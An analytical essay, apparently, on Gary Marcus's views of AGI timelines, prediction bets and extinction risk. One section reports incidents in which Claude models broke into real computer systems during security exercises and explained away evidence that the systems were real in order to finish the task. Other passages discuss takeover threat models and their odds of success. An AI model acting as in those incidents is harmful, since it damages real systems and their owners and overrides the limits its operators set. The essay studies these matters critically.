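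Marcus's point about guidance may well hold for the Riemann hypothesis, but it fits Navier–Stokes less well. OpenAI's agents had a proof after 88 hours, so no mathematician could have guided them for months. If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, though, they started from someone else's approach. Marcus also complained that the 250,000-page Riemann proof had so far yielded no new techniques, and mathematicians made a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes paper.

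Marcus's point about checking is stronger. Lean can reject a wrong proof at once, whereas nobody can check a business strategy or a diagnosis that way, and METR's evidence from Anthropic also comes largely from tasks with clear answers. But software is easier to test than medicine, and it is what AI companies make. The comparison with Deep Blue fails here because Deep Blue could play chess but could not help its makers design a better computer. Claude is a general-purpose model, and METR estimates that it is already speeding up work on its successors. In 2023 Marcus did not expect machines to improve themselves rapidly any time soon, and METR's finding is the best evidence so far that he was wrong. People still lead the research, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's own data in which Claude leads it by mid-2027.

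### How the definition decides the verdict

Marcus wrote that the Riemann proof did not mean AGI had arrived, and the proof could hardly have counted at all under a definition he helped to write. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus and Omohundro co-authored, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and divides cognition into ten areas worth 10 points each, so that a system scoring 100 is an AGI.

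GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics. The tests cover mathematics only as far as calculus, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its score. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that cannot retain anything new is hardly general. Such a system could still score 90. This is a good reason not to read 57 as "more than halfway to AGI", but it doesn't affect which systems pass, since a pass requires full marks in every area. For the forecasts, a more important gap is that this kind of definition leaves out acting independently and does not settle whether answering prompts is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

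The milestones therefore need not arrive in order. An AI could replace a company's research staff and still score below 100 because of poor hearing. Another could score 100 while being no better than one educated adult at anything, which is far below the *AI 2027* team's Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Neither would need the robotic skills that Metaculus requires. When the investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in October's *State of AI Report 2026*, he gave no definition, and Lee asks how anyone will grade it. Marcus's side of that argument is easier to defend, because a single persistent weakness would prove him right under any definition that requires an AI to do every cognitive task.

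### The tasks in the two bets

The bets list tasks instead of using the word. On 31 August Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level. Marcus (2026) replied on 2 September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that AI still appeared to have solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. He says he also offered Musk another million-dollar bet and again got no answer.

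The length of task a model can complete depends on how reliably it must succeed. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR uses the same curve to estimate the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the estimates were about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. Later models do better, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

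**Films and novels (both bets).** On Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 got all 10 points for reading and writing but only 4 for vision, so novels should be easier than films. Current models can probably answer most questions about a new novel's plot and characters. Films also require a model to follow faces, gestures and jokes for two hours. It is doubtful that current models can handle either "reliably".

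**Biographies and legal briefs (Brundage).** Models now write fluently, but the remaining obstacle is that they invent facts. If a model gets each citation right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a brief with 40 citations has a 67 percent chance of containing no citation errors. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance rises to 96 percent.

**New video games (Brundage).** This task requires vision and learning on the spot, and GPT-5 was weak at both. It is not yet known whether the models of late 2026 can learn almost any game within hours.

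**Bug-free code (both bets).** The speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff suggests that AI already does much of their programming. But those staff are experts who can catch its mistakes, and the bets require AI to work without an expert. The code must also be free of bugs, which few human programmers could promise for 10,000 lines.

AI has probably reached the standard for writing proofs a computer can check, a task in both bets. The Riemann proof relied on Lean and runs to 250,000 pages, so Claude can work with formal mathematics at a very large scale, at least with an expert's help. The 20 papers in the Brundage bet should be easier than a new proof of a famous conjecture, although AI would fail the task if it failed on any one of them.

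**Books and screenplays (Brundage).** No software can judge a novel the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, so the panel will have to decide whether a book deserves a Pulitzer or a screenplay an Oscar. AI's progress in mathematics gives little reason to expect it to write either.

**A Nobel-calibre discovery (Brundage).** The Riemann proof needed too much human guidance to count. The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate, but at public prices it cost at least six times the bet's suggested $1 million computing budget. The panel would also have to accept mathematics as science, which is debatable because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

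**An unfamiliar kitchen (Musk).** Robots seem far from passing this test. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person.

Marcus's "approximately zero" was defensible on 2 September if he was counting only tasks that AI had publicly completed under every condition. But the bet requires only that AI could do a task at modest cost, even if nobody has tried. The proofs probably meet that test by December.

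Brundage will still find it hard to win his bet in the year ahead. Even if AI masters all the ordinary and expert tasks, including bug-free code, he needs it to produce a prize-worthy book or screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. The Musk offer looks much worse for Marcus. If one system can already convert the proofs, it only has to learn to understand films and novels reliably, and it has until 2029 to do so.

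## 2025 and 2026: what Marcus says of the danger now

In September 2025, twelve years after his essay on Barrat, Marcus reviewed another book about machines wiping out humanity, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, for the *Times Literary Supplement*. Yudkowsky and Soares were more certain of disaster than Barrat had been. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the newsletter post announcing his review, Marcus summarized his own view as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

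### The review of Yudkowsky and Soares

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the book's argument. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and nothing in physics rules it out. Engineers "grow" a modern AI, rather than writing it line by line, by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave. Training it to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to act as if it wants things, just as a chess program acts as if it wants to protect its queen. But it may not end up wanting what its makers intended. Evolution similarly favoured people who survived and reproduced, but those people crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals that are just as unforeseen, to have little use for people and to win any conflict with them. They therefore want an international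 treaty to stop all research that could lead to one.

Marcus reduced this to three premises, which Mowshowitz quotes in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

1. Superintelligence will inevitably come, and it will be smarter than people.
2. An AI that surpasses every person in intelligence is bound to try to wipe out humanity.
3. People can do nothing to stop this threat except not build superintelligence.

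He largely accepted that superintelligence will come, but wrote that the other two premises were "not nearly as firm" as the book made out. He agreed that superintelligence might arrive relatively soon, that nobody yet knows how to make machines behave in ways compatible with human interests, and that finding out will be very hard. He also conceded that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks, though in 2013 he had expected AI to do more good than harm in the long run.

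Marcus disputed the claim that superhuman AI will seek to eliminate people by pointing out that existing AI has shown no malice. Mowshowitz replies that Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict malice. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if machines don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Barrat had said much the same about field mice, and Marcus had repeated the argument about battles for resources in his own essay. His 2025 objection therefore addresses a weaker argument than the one he took seriously in 2013.

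Kraus's better objection is that AI development differs from evolution. Engineers can pause it, test the results and make changes, which no one could do with evolution. Companies also have to sell useful products and obey the law. This doesn't guarantee that they will get an AI's goals right, but it weakens the comparison with ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone may reveal little about one that could. Their answer depends on a sharp break between the two kinds of AI, and Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect one.

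Marcus also doubted that the machines would be certain to win. He quoted the Prussian field marshal Moltke's remark that no plan survives contact with the enemy, and he expected people to unite and fight back. Mowshowitz thinks Marcus is wrong, but rightly adds that it hardly matters, because a large chance of losing would be reason enough not to build the machines. Marcus's objection counts against the certainty of the book's title. The authors write on their website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that they did not mean the title to express complete certainty, though they still consider extinction overwhelmingly likely.

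His last objection was that the AI in the book's takeover story has to succeed at one improbable thing after another, and the chance of succeeding at all of them should be tiny. If a takeover needs five steps and each has an even chance of working, the chance that all five work is about 3 percent. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the story has backup plans. If it can try three independent approaches to each step, its chance of completing a step rises to 87.5 percent, and its chance of completing all five rises to 51 percent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since people might notice a failed one and respond in time to make the next one harder.

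Marcus would have liked the book to cover more about other ways to build AI, including systems with built-in axioms such as "avoid causing harm to humans". Mowshowitz answers that such axioms are known not to work, and that Isaac Asimov wrote his robot stories about how they fail. Marcus himself said in 2019 that a machine would first have to understand what "harm" is.

### Extinction by 2030

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon then repeated the warning to the television presenter Anderson Cooper.

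Marcus answered on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. He believed Coxon's account of what people at the two companies think, and found it terrifying that they kept building something they considered so dangerous. He wrote in another post that he disagreed with Coxon "around timing"; Josh Marshall quotes that post in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

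In his reply to Cooper, Marcus also wrote that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually, but that they were not trying to take over the world and would not be any time soon. Even if a superintelligent machine did want to, he argued, it would need a way to kill every last person, and he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how it could. He thought that people who predict doom underrate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. He took a similar position in 2023, when he called the threat of extinction "overblown" in an interview that The Star published.

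Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, had publicly backed Coxon the day before. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making sure a superintelligence's goals are compatible with human ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar figures from others, including 10 to 20 percent from Hinton, and notes that such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Marshall doubts that anyone has a sound way to calculate these probabilities. Hubinger's estimate shows that an expert with inside knowledge is seriously worried, but it isn't the explanation Marcus asked for. It is also compatible with the title of Marcus's post, since most of that risk could fall after 2030.

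Yudkowsky and Soares answer Marcus's demand for an explanation with an analogy to chess. A player facing a much stronger chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its exact moves. They think people can likewise foresee that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without foreseeing how.

This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a detailed plan of attack, but it answers only part of what Marcus asked. A chess program wins by trapping one king, often with many of the loser's pieces still on the board. To argue that defeat would mean extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate claim that the AI would consume the Earth's resources. The comparison also assumes an even start. A strong player can lose when starting without a queen, and people would begin the conflict in control of the power stations and chip factories. But they could give that advantage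 away. Mowshowitz expects that people will probably put AI in charge without the AI having to push them. Marcus had worried in 2014 that people were already handing power to automated systems.

In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, from July 2025, Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction from "vanishingly unlikely" to perhaps 3 percent, because of Elon Musk. Musk's company xAI had just released a model, Grok 4, and could not stop it from producing antisemitic and violent text. Musk had also said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus feared that some reckless and extremely powerful person might spread poorly controlled AI through robots and weapons. A 3 percent chance of extinction is a serious risk. The estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with his complaint about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in the subtitle of his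 2026 post, unless he meant only stories in which machines turn on people of their own accord.

He also argued in the 2026 post that a decade of such talk had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He wrote that every time someone warns that AI will kill everyone, investors put in billions more. He gave no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons to invest, such as the rapid improvement of the models. One of his examples of the doomers' talent for publicity was "the Pause letter", which he had signed himself in 2023. Even if he is right about the money, that doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

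Marcus's complaint about research funding has changed too. In 2013 he thought the world spent far too little on studying such risks. He now estimates that the doomers have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, and says that none of the safety work they funded has produced a working solution to the main problem.

### Barrat's second warning

Barrat published another book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in September 2025. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he now imagines a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than humans, up from a thousand times for the Busy Child in his 2013 book. He still thinks it would probably take steps to destroy humanity. According to Kirkus Reviews, he blames fierce competition between technology companies for the urgency of the threat.

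The new book also deals at length with the AI already in use. Its table of contents lists a chapter on systems that are "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal" and another called "Generative AI on trial", followed by three chapters on the intelligence explosion. Marcus has made the same complaints about current AI for years, so he and Barrat now agree more about current AI than they did in 2013. Their views on extinction have diverged. Barrat considers it the likely result of superintelligence, while Marcus considers it very unlikely.

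### Reckless without malice

In 2013, it was a theoretical question whether goal-seeking machines acquire harmful aims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* provided some evidence in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online.

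Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to finish the exercise. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to escape oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop the task.

These models were not seeking survival or resources for their own sake, which fits Marcus's view that machines are not trying to take over. Their behavior also closely resembles the problem he described on CBS in 2013, of machines doing what people tell them when people wanted something else. But the incidents weaken his argument from the absence of malice, because the models did real damage without any.

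These exercises do not settle whether Omohundro was right. His chess robot would seek money and survival only as a means to more chess, so a machine with his "basic AI drives" could also show no goal beyond its task. A better test would be whether a model resists being switched off or gathers far more resources than its task requires, which these exercises were not designed to measure.

Anthropic was also investigating its own products. In July it had largely accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, but it later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. METR has agreed to investigate independently. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident, the model responsible took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, though always after stating that the setting was simulated, which was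 true of the recreation.

The incidents also bear on one of Kraus's criticisms of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus found it implausible that the makers of the AI in the book's story, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, do no real safety testing. Anthropic did test its models before release, but the tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### The harms Marcus puts first

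Marcus's main concerns in late 2026 are misuse, unreliable systems and concentrated power. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, published on 24 October, he lists fake pornography of real people, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, governments' subtle influence on what chatbots say, and the losses of artists and writers whose work AI companies took. He adds a wave of hacking that some people call "Black October", and a chance that AI will bring down the whole economy. He admits that the effects on jobs have been milder than some people expected and that friends of his get a lot out of AI, mainly for coding. He still thinks it is easy to argue that generative AI has harmed society on balance, though he doesn't try to measure these very different harms and benefits against each other.

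Marcus warns that AI will cost lives and that the White House's reliance on companies to police themselves leaves infrastructure vulnerable (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). In his July 2025 post, he had asked for legal liability, audits, malpractice standards and international treaties.

| Question | Marcus in 2013 | Marcus in 2025 and 2026 |
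|---|---|---|
| When will machines overtake people? | Human-level AI in 2045 at the earliest; machines ahead in nearly every field by 2100 | Superintelligence "might come relatively soon", but AGI will not arrive in 2027 |
| Will machines turn on people? | They might fight people for resources, but this is "not guaranteed" | They are not trying to take over and will not be any time soon |
| Could AI end the species? | There are serious arguments that it could, but nobody can calculate the risk | Perhaps a 3 percent chance, mainly because of reckless people; not by 2030 |
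| Can people give machines good values? | This is "the real question" | Nobody knows how, and training data alone will not do it |
| Which danger comes first? | A distant one that people neglect | Misuse, unreliable systems and concentrated power |
| Is AI worth the risk? | Probably, in the long run | Perhaps not; it may already have done more harm than good |
| What should people do? | Spend more on research into the risks | Regulate the companies and hold them liable |
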